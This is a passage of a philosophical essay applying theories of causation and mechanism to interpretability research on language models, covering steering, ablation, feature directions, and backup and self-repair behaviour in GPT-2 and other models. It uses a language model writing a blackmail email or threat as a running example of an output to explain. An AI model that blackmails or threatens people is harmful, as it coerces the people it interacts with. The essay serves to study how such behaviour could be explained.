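Glennan thinks that production and relevance are different relations between different kinds of things. Production holds between events connected by a continuous process, while relevance holds between an event and the many kinds of facts on which it counterfactually depends. He applies this to natural selection, where individual organisms live, breed and die, and only those events are productive. But to explain why a trait has become common, we may have to mention a fact about the whole population, which is relevant without producing anything. This is probably the most promising way to combine the two sides, although it means giving up the hope that describing the productive process will be enough to explain the outcome.

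### What happened, and what would have happened

Bogen and Machamer also object that counterfactuals are about what would happen, while causes are about what did. Suppose a woman takes an aspirin and her headache goes away. Whether it would have lasted without the aspirin depends on whether she would have taken something else or gone to sleep, or whether the headache was about to end anyway. It is hard to say what would make an answer true, and even with one we wouldn't know any more about what the aspirin did in her body.

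Machamer and colleagues accept some counterfactuals, for example that if one particular base in a stretch of DNA were different, the cell would make a protein that binds more tightly. But they think the activities are more basic and support the counterfactual, while Psillos thinks the reverse. An experiment probably couldn't decide between them, since both sides expect the same result from every intervention.

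The complaint is strongest when we want to explain a single event, because counterfactuals can miss how it actually came about, as they do when there is a backup cause. It is weaker when we want to explain a capacity. When we say that a worm can back away from a touch, we are already saying what it would do if something touched it.

### A history or a set of parts

Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation of a phenomenon describes the earlier events that led to it. A constitutive explanation describes how its parts and their organisation make it up. If a balloon expands, the etiological explanation may include someone heating it. The constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside are moving faster and hitting the walls harder.

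A history can explain something without describing any mechanism. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, and people knew this before they knew much about how smoke damages cells. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. A constitutive explanation requires knowing what parts a system has and which of them are relevant to the behaviour, because most systems have many parts that contribute nothing to it.

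The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate in a language model, because the history of an output, from the prompt onwards, runs through the model's own parts. The same vector might belong both to the history of one blackmail email and to the constitutive explanation of the model's capacity to write such emails.

### Testing whether something is a part

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver based a test for the components of a mechanism on how neuroscientists identify them. Under this test, called mutual manipulability, a thing inside a system is a component in the system's behaviour if some intervention on the thing's activity would change the behaviour and some intervention on the behaviour, such as setting it going, would change the thing's activity.

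For example, when you touch the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, it backs up. To find out whether a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML is part of the mechanism, a researcher could destroy the neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. She could also touch the worm and record from the neuron. The test excludes things that merely accompany the behaviour. Blood flow in parts of the brain rises when someone performs a mental task, but Craver argues that preventing the rise wouldn't stop the person from performing the task, so the extra blood flow isn't a component.

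The problem is intervening on the whole. In Woodward's theory, an intervention on one variable can affect the outcome only through that variable. But the worm's backing up is made of the activities of its neurons and muscles, so nobody can change it without directly changing some of them. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter considered three ways to understand such an intervention. It might change the whole, which then changes the part; it might change the part, which then changes the whole; or it might change both at once. In the first two cases a whole and its part would be cause and effect, and nearly everyone in this debate agrees that they can't be, for the same reason that saying a sentence can't cause you to say its first half. In the third case the change isn't an intervention in Woodward's sense. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, argues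 similarly that Craver's test, Woodward's theory and the ban on causation between parts and wholes are inconsistent.

### Matched experiments

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the experiments were fine and that philosophers, Craver included, had pictured them badly. They describe the worm's behaviour as a process with an input, the touch, and an output, the backward movement. When the researcher touches the worm, she is only intervening on the input. The touch comes before the neuron's firing and isn't made of it, so it can cause it in the ordinary way. They then give four conditions that together are enough to show that something is a component:

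1. When the input is present and we inhibit the part, the output changes or fails to happen.
2. When we stimulate the part, the output happens.
3. When we supply the input and get the output, we also detect the part's activity.
4. The activity that we inhibit or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity that we detect, and within an overlapping range.

The last condition, matching, is new. Craver and colleagues imagine that touching the worm makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and that an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the neuron steadily at 80 hertz. These are different activities, even though she could describe both as "activating" the neuron, so we learn little about the first from the second. The strength of the stimulus can also fail to match. A very strong stimulus can kill a neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't. They admit they can't yet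 say in general what counts as the same kind of activity or as enough overlap.

Interpretability researchers run similar experiments. Ablation inhibits a component, steering stimulates one, and recording activations on ordinary prompts detects what a component does when nobody interferes with it. By this criterion, successful steering would meet only the second condition. To meet the matching condition, the steered activations would also have to resemble those that ordinary prompts bring about, and the researchers would have to check this separately.

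Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the criterion turns constitution into a kind of causation. Touching the worm changes the input, but changing the phenomenon, which is the relation between input and output, would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. None of the four conditions involves such a change, so applying them is just the ordinary problem of finding the causes between an input and an output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* reaches much the same conclusion, that the criterion avoids the incoherence by eliminating what was distinctive about constitution. That is a serious loss for someone who wants a special non-causal kind of explanation, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know which parts take part in the process.

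Baumgartner and Casini also point out that the criterion can't rule anything out. It only states what is enough to show that something is a component, so a candidate that fails a condition may still be one. Craver and colleagues accept this, because they think some real components fail. If you remove one of a person's two kidneys, the other takes over and the concentration of the blood plasma hardly changes, although both kidneys had been regulating it. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is part of what makes the bicycle go, but you can't propel a bicycle by stimulating the bracket.

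The 2007 book had a rule for exclusion that handles both examples. A thing is irrelevant if changing it doesn't affect the behaviour and changing the behaviour doesn't affect it. The rule doesn't exclude the kidney, because its activity changes when the body has more salt to deal with, or the bracket, because the bicycle won't work without it. The rule would still fail for something both redundant and inert, like one of several bolts that hold the bracket in place. Baumgartner and Casini prefer a different theory, called No De-Coupling. According to *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, we find that we can never break the link between a whole and some of its parts by intervening, and we infer that those parts constitute the whole because this best explains why we can't.

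### What the experiments are evidence for

Craver and colleagues say that to be a component is to lie causally between the input and the output. Baumgartner and Casini find this unclear. On the simplest reading, it means only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. But then two experiments would be enough to show that a part is a component, one showing that the input affects the part and one showing that the part affects the output, and the matching condition would be unnecessary. The neuron that the experimenter drives at 80 hertz would lie on such a path, since some change in the input affects it and some change in it affects the output.

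Craver and colleagues seem to want more than a path. They believe that causal dependence requires a productive process between cause and effect, and they say that successful manipulation is evidence of this process but doesn't constitute it. They cite Salmon's argument about a ball that goes into the goal off the referee's head. Hitting the referee probably made a goal less likely, but the bounce was one of the steps that led to the goal. So we can't define an intermediate step only by how much it raises the chance of the outcome, and we also need a continuous process.

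They don't say what production is. They hope for an account that covers both events like touching a worm and mechanisms that work by inhibition or disconnection, which are common in biology. Hall's account would not cover both. Suppose a touch excites a neuron whose only effect is to silence a second neuron. The second neuron normally stops a third from firing by itself and making the worm move. The first neuron could meet all four conditions. The touch has no effect when the neuron is silenced, and stimulating the neuron makes the worm move. The neuron also responds to the touch, and the stimulation can match its natural firing. But this is double prevention, so by Hall's standard the neuron makes a difference to the movement without helping to produce it. Either some components of mechanisms don't produce anything, or production is a broader relation than Hall thought.

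## What does the causal work in a network, and what that leaves for features

When a language model answers a question, a computer goes through a physical process, so production must happen at some level. It is less clear whether the things that interpretability researchers name, such as attention heads and features, produce anything. Nobody seems to have applied Hall's distinction to neural networks by name, so the answers here are inferences from his account and from the theories of mechanism. The four main candidates for the producer are the physical states of the chip, the arithmetic operations, the components that the architecture defines, and the features and circuits that researchers discover. Useful questions about each candidate are whether it does anything, whether it is a part of the network, and whether a connected process runs through it.

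### The chip and the arithmetic

The chip meets the requirements most easily. Its transistors switch and its memory cells hold and release charge, which clearly count as activities, and an engineer could identify these parts under a microscope. The events between the arrival of a prompt and the choice of a token also form a continuous series in space and time, as Locality requires.

Even so, a transistor is a slightly awkward example of production. The current through it comes from the power supply, and the voltage at its control terminal only determines whether that current can flow. Salmon and Dowe would trace most of the energy in a chip's output to the power supply, and one could argue that lowering a barrier to a current is double prevention. Hall's device with two signals suggests that both descriptions could be right. An input signal helps to produce the output when we describe the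 circuit as an engineer would, but it only removes an obstacle when we describe the electrons.

The bigger problem is that the chip's states don't answer the questions people ask about models well. The same model can run on different kinds of chip. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, points out that computers usually simulate networks through matrix operations, and only rare brain-inspired hardware gives each neuron its own physical node. One multiplier on a chip may therefore serve thousands of neurons in turn, and no piece of silicon is a particular attention head. A complete history of the chip would explain the blackmail email the way a complete history of the pool table explains the shot, with irrelevant details such as chalk and heat included.

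The arithmetic stays nearly the same from one chip to another, but "multiplication" can mean two things. One is a mathematical fact, such as 2 × 3 = 6, which doesn't produce anything. The other is a physical event, in which voltages that stand for 2 and 3 lead to voltages that stand for 6. This event can produce another event, but then the physical circuit does the producing, and "multiplies" describes what the circuit does.

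The model does not determine the individual operations either. Programmers often compute all the heads in a layer with one large matrix multiplication, and software may reorder the additions to save time. Two runs could therefore perform different sequences of operations and produce the same email.

### Components, circuits and directions

Attention heads and neurons have a better claim to be parts, because the architecture's equations define them and researchers can remove them one at a time or swap their outputs. Their activities are also unusually well specified. For an attention head, "attends" stands for a definite series of steps, from comparing a query with the keys to adding a vector to the stream, so it is more than a filler term. A connected process also runs through a head, if "connected" means that the program computes each number from earlier ones, though the numbers may be stored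 on several different chips. Whether this is production depends on whether a head's activity is just many physical events under a more useful description. Hall's remark that production can look different at different levels allows for that possibility.

A circuit is made of these components, so it has as good a claim to doing causal work as they do. It is less clear whether a feature, in the sense of a direction, does causal work, because no single component holds it and usually no line of the program computes how strongly it is present. A sparse autoencoder does compute this, but the model can run without it.

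To see what a direction contributes, let d be a direction of length one and write the stream vector as h = f·d + r, where f is how far h extends along d and r is everything else. Leaving out the rescaling step, a neuron with input weights w computes

w·h = f(w·d) + w·r

So the feature contributes f(w·d) to what the neuron receives, which is the nearest thing to a process running through the feature. However, the same equation holds for any direction, including one chosen at random, just as the cue ball transmits chalk as well as momentum. A direction is worth calling a feature if it makes a difference, meaning that w·d is large in neurons that matter to the output, so that changing f would change the output. The neuron's response also depends on the rest of the vector. If w·r is negative enough, a neuron of the original kind outputs zero with or without the feature's contribution.

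In a steered run, the program adds a multiple of d to the stream, and this addition is an event that can help produce what follows. In an ordinary run, many separate updates add up to a vector that extends some way along d, so no single event corresponds to the feature unless some head or neuron happens to write in just that direction. Steering may therefore supply a producer that the ordinary run lacked.

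A vector that stands for desperation might do causal work in a network, but its meaning does not. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the vehicles of representations, such as this vector, causally interact with one another and generate the output, while their contents help us make sense of those interactions.

### Reading a network as a mechanism

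Philosophers who describe networks as mechanisms mostly adopt the language of activities. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) think researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, and look for a system's functional organisation, meaning "the organised activities of their functionally relevant components". These components may be circuits or patterns spread over many neurons.

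Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Neurons in the early layers detect simple patterns, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves. To check whether the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images and found that changing the colour and fill made no difference. One member then set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the algorithm the team thought it had found, and this network responded to the same images much as InceptionV1 did.

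Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that a wrong account would probably have failed. It is good evidence about the algorithm but not about production, because a rebuilt network would pass as long as its neurons depended on one another in the same way. Their general account also requires only difference-making, since they count as relevant any robust pattern that underlies or maintains the system's behaviour and matters to the investigator's goals.

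Rabiza uses the language more literally. In his account, the entities in a network are vehicles that could exist in any physical medium, and the activities are the manipulations they undergo. A strict mechanist would object that an explanation has to describe the parts that do the computing, and the specification of a network leaves out the hardware. Rabiza replies that the specification constrains the hardware, since any machine that runs the network must have parts that can take on enough different states. We can therefore treat it as a "mechanism sketch" that deliberately omits some of the structure. He also argues that we can explain a computing system by the functions of its parts even if it exists only on paper, as mathematicians do for Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape.

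Rabiza assumes, without defending it at length, that neurons are abstractions of pieces of hardware and that their activities ultimately consist of physical events. Production can then take place in the chip. But his reply about Turing machines seems to give up this role for production, since a machine that nobody has built produces nothing.

Millière and Buckner also speak of entities and activities, but they rely on Woodward for what makes a relation causal. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stays fixed. On this account, too, a cause only has to make a difference to its effect. They contrast causation in this sense with merely being able to read information off the activations. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but this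 doesn't show that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene on it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the most demanding definition of the field, as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network alone, without the software around it that chooses tokens or calls other tools. The random choices that went into one particular blackmail email would therefore fall outside the field. An ontic explanation refers to real, physical entities, not just helpful idealisations. A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies "the causal processes that produce phenomena" and follows them from cause to effect without gaps. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could refute.

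Taken literally, the causal-mechanistic condition requires production. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Woodward, Salmon and Lewis together for it, and of the three only Salmon has a theory of production. They also describe a neural network as a mathematical object, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation made of physical entities. They judge an explanation by whether it is faithful, meaning that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations. This test is stricter than matching the outputs, but it still compares values, and a match between two series of values doesn't show what produced either of them.

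Part of the trouble is that interpretability researchers use "mechanistic" in four senses, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical sense covers work that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any work that describes a network's insides. The other two senses are cultural. One covers whatever comes out of a community that grew up around AI safety, and the other covers interpretability research in general. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from methods that highlight the pixels that most influenced an image's classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that current work under the label rarely refers to causality.

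Even in the narrow sense, a mechanism is only a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. The equations for the poisoned coffee would qualify, though they don't describe what poison does to a body. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that some researchers prefer a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to give a complete causal pathway from input to output. Under that definition, induction heads would explain only part of a prediction. We would also need to know how the model detects that A B A B A is a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier Bs to predicting another B. The stricter definition resembles Salmon's requirement that causal processes be continuous, but it applies to a chain of variables rather than a path through space.

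### Whether features are what a network computes with

A direction can make a difference to the output without being one of the variables that the network computes with. The best-known illustration is a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The trained network represents each number as an angle, by means of sines and cosines at several frequencies. To add two angles x and y, it could use the identity

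cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This requires multiplying the activations that stand for x by those that stand for y, but the feed-forward neurons can only take weighted sums and replace negative results with zero.

The first study of this network checked every possible input and found that the block's output was well described by such products, but it did not explain how the block multiplied. One researcher later suggested that the neurons approximate squares with pieces of straight lines, which would be enough to multiply because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A further study found that the neurons instead work together to approximate an integral of a trigonometric function, roughly by adding up many thin slices. The exact value of this integral is the answer the network needs.

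The description in terms of products was right about what the block outputs, but that doesn't show that cos x cos y is a step in the computation. Researchers needed several attempts to establish this, even though the network was small enough to test on every input. The cases in which researchers can confidently say which variables a network computes with all seem to come from small models trained on artificial tasks.

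Sparse autoencoders add another reason for doubt. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, along six directions. A large autoencoder might instead give each of the nine combinations its own direction, since then each object activates only one direction rather than two. Turning up the "red square" direction would probably make the model talk about red squares, so that direction would pass a steering test. An even larger autoencoder could have a direction for every example in its training data.

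Williams and colleagues would not see this as a failure. They deny that a network has one true decomposition, because mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms and no level is more mechanistic than the rest. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That standard seems right if we want to sort inputs into groups that the network treats alike, which nine directions do perfectly well. But if the claim is that a feature produced the output in an ordinary run, it matters whether later layers read colour and shape separately. A network that reads them separately could handle a combination that was absent from its training data, and we couldn't predict this from a list of nine directions.

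### The exclusion argument

Suppose researchers have found a direction that later layers do read. The feature might still seem to have no causal role, since the activations already determine the output. Jaegwon Kim made this worry famous in the debate about mind and body. Many philosophers think that a mental state such as an intention isn't identical to any one brain state, because different brain states could realise it. They also think that it supervenes on brain states, which means that two people couldn't differ in their intentions without differing physically. Kim argued that, on this view, intentions don't cause anything.

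His argument depends on an exclusion principle. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies state it as the claim that if a property F is causally sufficient for G, then no distinct property that supervenes on F causes G. When you reach for a glass, some physical state of your brain is causally sufficient for the movement. Your intention supervenes on that state and is distinct from it, so by this principle the intention does not cause the movement.

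The same reasoning applies to features. How far a vector extends along d supervenes on the vector, since identical vectors must extend equally far. It is distinct from the vector, since many other vectors extend just as far. And the vector, together with the weights and the activations at other positions, is sufficient for the next-token scores. By the principle, the feature therefore doesn't cause the scores.

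The principle is plausible if causing something is like pushing it, since a push that is enough to move a cart leaves nothing for anything else to do. Difference-making isn't like this, because an outcome can depend on many things at once. To show that the scores don't depend on the feature, one would have to show that they would have been the same if the feature had been different. The fact that the activations are sufficient for the scores doesn't show this, because the activations would also have been different if the feature had been.

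For this reason, Barry Loewer advises Kim's opponents to accept that our actions have both mental and physical causes. According to *Kim's dilemma* (Russo 2016), Loewer would simply endorse the overdetermination this involves. If a feature and the activations that realise it both count as causes, it is no coincidence that they occur together, because the feature can't be present without some activations that realise it. It would be a strange coincidence if every action had two independent causes, like two assassins who happen to shoot at the same moment.

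Kim replies that dependence isn't enough, because we are agents only if our minds produce our movements. Russo challenges this premise by appealing to double prevention in the processes that underlie mental causation. Muscle contraction is a standard example. A nerve signal makes a muscle release calcium, which moves aside a protein that was stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping each other. By Hall's standard the signal doesn't produce the contraction, but nobody concludes that we never move our arms. Kim's premise matters even less for studying a network, since a researcher can ask why a model wrote a threat without deciding whether the model is an agent.

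Some philosophers doubt that the exclusion argument works on any view of causation. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that its premises don't fit well with any systematic theory. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. This is a particular problem for using the argument against features, because activations are above that level too. They are numbers that many different patterns of charge could realise. If the activations exclude features as causes, then the physical states of the chip exclude the activations for the same reason. Someone who says that a model is "just multiplying matrices" therefore can't appeal to Kim, because his argument would also exclude the multiplication as a cause.

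### Proportionality

Loewer's reply allows both features and activations to be causes. Stephen Yablo's work suggests that it is sometimes better to cite the feature. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) summarises his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, who pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo thinks it is better to say that the target's being red caused her to peck than that its being scarlet did, and even that only the first claim is true. He holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, and "scarlet" is too specific because she would have pecked at any shade of red.

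List and Menzies turn this idea into a test. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose that 150 mg or more of a drug cures an illness and any smaller dose doesn't. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because patients who take 200 mg also recover. Only taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions, so that is what made the difference.

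The first condition requires a small departure from Lewis. In his theory, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one itself. If Sophie's target was red and she pecked, it would follow automatically that she would peck if it were red, and the first condition would never exclude anything that had actually happened. List and Menzies therefore count situations that differ from the actual one only in unimportant ways as equally close.

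They apply the test to experiments by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, who recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Very different patterns of individual spikes can have the same average rate. A monkey with the same intention but slightly different spikes would presumably have reached for the same target. So the intention made the difference to the reaching, and the exact pattern of spikes, although sufficient for it, did not.

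Kim's principle is therefore false if "causes" means "makes a difference to". List and Menzies also consider a more careful principle, that an effect never has difference-makers at both levels, and find that it holds in some systems but not others. When other realisations of the higher-level property would have led to the same effect, the higher-level property excludes its realiser, which they call downwards exclusion. In other cases the lower-level property excludes the higher one, as Kim thought it always did. Both properties can make a difference when any small change in the actual realisation would have removed the effect.

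A feature can make a difference to a model's output when the exact activations that realise it don't. Suppose a model's next token is "Rome" whenever the residual stream at some layer extends more than 3 units along a certain direction, and "Paris" otherwise. In one run it extends 5 units and the model writes "Rome". Extending more than 3 units made the difference, because otherwise the model would have written "Paris". The exact activations in that run were sufficient for "Rome", but they didn't make the difference, because many other vectors would also have led to "Rome".

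To find out whether a real feature is like this, researchers need to change f while keeping r the same and, in separate experiments, change r while keeping f the same, for example by taking r from other prompts. Steering does the first. Repeating it on many prompts partly does the second, since r varies between prompts, but an average effect can hide prompts on which the feature did nothing.

### When the reply fails

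A feature fails most simply when the output also depends on the rest of the vector. If the same value of f leads to "Rome" with one r and to "Paris" with another that is just as similar, the first condition fails, and the feature isn't what made the difference. This is probably common, because whether a neuron responds to a feature depends on its other inputs. A feature can also pass over a narrow range of prompts and fail over a wider one. List and Menzies leave it to context to settle which situations are relevantly similar, so a claim that a feature made the difference is incomplete until someone says which inputs it covers.

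Another difficulty is that their result covers only deterministic causes, while a language model picks its tokens at random. The test can apply to the scores or probabilities that the network computes, because the same input always gives the same values, apart from rounding. It doesn't directly apply to whether the model writes a particular blackmail email.

Proportionality also does not favour features that people can understand. For example, belonging to the set of all vectors that the later layers would turn into "Rome" meets both conditions perfectly. But saying that the model wrote "Rome" because its activations were of the kind that lead to "Rome" explains almost nothing. A feature with a readable label usually meets the conditions only approximately. We can therefore use proportionality to show that the exact activations are too specific, but not to show that the label is right.

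It's also unclear whether we should compare single properties at all, since Woodward's version of proportionality concerns variables, which can have as many values as we like. A variable that ranges over every possible activation vector captures everything about how the output depends on the activations. Woodward's later view is that proportionality permits coarser variables but doesn't require them. He adds that in practice nobody has the complete physical description that would best meet this standard. That is true of pigeons, but researchers can record every activation in a network. They prefer features because people can't follow a list of billions of numbers, which is a good reason but not a fact about causation.

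In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work. The discussion casts doubt on their main claim, that the exclusion principle is false of difference-making. If Jäger is right, a defender of features can't assume that Kim's argument affects only production.

None of this would satisfy someone who agrees with Machamer, Darden and Craver that there must be an activity at every step. They would want to know which heads and neurons wrote to the direction, which ones read from it, and what they did with what they read. Researchers can sometimes find this out in a network, because they can compute w·d for every later neuron. The resulting explanation would mention the feature, but the heads and neurons would do the producing.

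## Network parts that produce without making a difference, and the reverse

If heads and neurons do the producing in a network, Hall's stories are a reason to doubt that researchers can identify the producers by removing heads and neurons one at a time and seeing what changes. Applied to the stories, this method would miss Suzy's throw, which broke the bottle, and pick out Billy's shot, which didn't help to produce the bombing. Networks can contain parts of both kinds, and a few artificial neurons are enough to show how.

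### Two small networks

ReLU is the function that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, and let

n = ReLU(b − 2a), y = ReLU(1 − n)

When a and b are both 1, b − 2a is −1, so n is 0 and y is 1. If we change a to 0, n becomes 1 and y becomes 0, so the output depends on a. But a can affect y only by keeping n at 0, and the whole value of y comes from the constant 1 in the second equation. This is double prevention, with the constant corresponding to Suzy's bombing run, n to Enemy's attack, and a to Billy's shot. We can call this the suppression network.

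Hall's test for producers also excludes a. The test picks out the events that would have been enough for the outcome if nothing else had happened. With both inputs at 0, n is 0 and y is still 1, so the constant is enough by itself. If b is 0, y also stops depending on a, because n is then 0 whatever a is. The input a subtracts 2 from what n receives whether b is 0 or 1, but b determines whether this matters to the output, just as the importance of Billy's shot depended on what a distant base was going to order.

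The comparison is imperfect because nothing travels from Billy's shot to Suzy's plane, whereas a computer that runs this network stores the 0 it computes for n and then subtracts it from 1. An unbroken series of steps runs from a to y, so a might count as a producer if we describe the arithmetic instead of the neurons. We could also define p = 1 − n and say that a turns p on and p turns y on. The numbers would be the same, but the description would no longer involve prevention. Zero is a natural "off" state for a ReLU neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, so it makes sense to say that something silenced it. A direction in the residual stream has no natural zero, since researchers choose the baseline, so claims that one direction suppresses another are less secure.

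In the other network, let

m = ReLU(a), r = ReLU(b − m), y = m + r

When a and b are both 1, m is 1, r is 0 and y is 1. If we remove m by setting it to 0, r becomes 1 and y stays 1. So m makes no difference to the output, even though it produced all of the output in the original run. This is a case of preemption, and we can call this network the backup network. If b had been 0, m would have produced the output in the same way, but removing it would have changed y to 0.

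The total effect of m is the change in y when we alter m and let everything after it respond, and here it is zero. The direct effect is the change in y when we alter m but hold r at its value in the original run, which was 0. Removing m then takes y from 1 to 0. The direct effect is probably the closest thing interpretability researchers have to a measure of production, but it is still a counterfactual about a situation that the network's equations rule out, since r would not have stayed at 0 if m were removed.

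### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered backups by accident in GPT-2 small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification, the task of working out, for example, that John gave the drink to Mary. On 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

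Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible using path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced only what each head sent directly to the output scores, using the head's activation on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. Patching any of three heads in the last few layers greatly reduced the gap between the two scores. These heads, which the researchers called name movers, attended mostly to "Mary" and copied it. The researchers also confirmed that each one copied names in general. The name was among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

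They then knocked out all the name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages, and the gap between the scores fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that now affected the scores directly, and called the eight strongest backup name movers. So the name movers had large direct effects, but even removing them all together made little difference to the output.

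The real backups were a less clear-cut case than r in the small network, because they were already doing something in the ordinary run. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The knockout increased their influence on the answer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) adds two observations that make the case look more like preemption. On a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed. They also start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups may respond to the same signal, with the name movers, which come earlier, writing something that suppresses the later heads. If so, the name movers stand to the backups as m stands to r.

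### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout is not the full explanation, because they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without it.

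"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers removed one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer on the score of the model's preferred answer. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. For example, layer 20 contributed more after they removed layer 18. The effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle of the network, the changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

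However, only part of the 70% came from anything like a backup. Late feed-forward blocks normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, and when McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that had been raising this score, the blocks lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of this. Suppose a component adds x to a score, and a later component responds by adding −0.7x. Removing the earlier component also removes the response, so the score drops by only 0.3x even though the direct effect was x.

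This causal structure differs from preemption because no other component was ready to supply x. The component makes a small difference because it has two opposite effects, like Hitchcock's birth control pills, which can cause clots but also prevent a condition that causes them. McGrath and colleagues found that the increase in later attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when they removed earlier layers, and that by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the feed-forward blocks. Measuring compensation therefore doesn't show that a backup exists.

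Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour in individual heads and on ordinary text, using several families of models and, for most of the smaller ones, a million tokens. They call it self-repair and define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token when a head's output is replaced, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. In the backup network, these are 0 and −1, so self-repair is 1, meaning the repair is complete. If a head in a real model has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

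Some of the repair came from the rescaling step that simplified accounts of the transformer leave out. Before the network computes its scores, it divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the network then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

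Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss, without any other head or neuron changing its output. For one head in a small model, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure only a rough indication.

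Rushing and Nanda also found that a few neurons often did much of the repair on a given token, but that these neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For one head they examined closely, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. This suggests that heads don't have dedicated backups. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves by design, but they now suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of putting the network into states that no input would produce.

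They also ask whether a head is irrelevant or "important yet compensated for" when it has a large direct effect that the network fully repairs. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether we should hold the original layer responsible for the output, or the parts that would have compensated. Hall's distinction lets us answer both questions. In the ordinary run, the head helped to produce the output and the parts that would have compensated did not, but the head made no difference to the output because those parts would have made up for its absence.

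### Layers that undo the layer before

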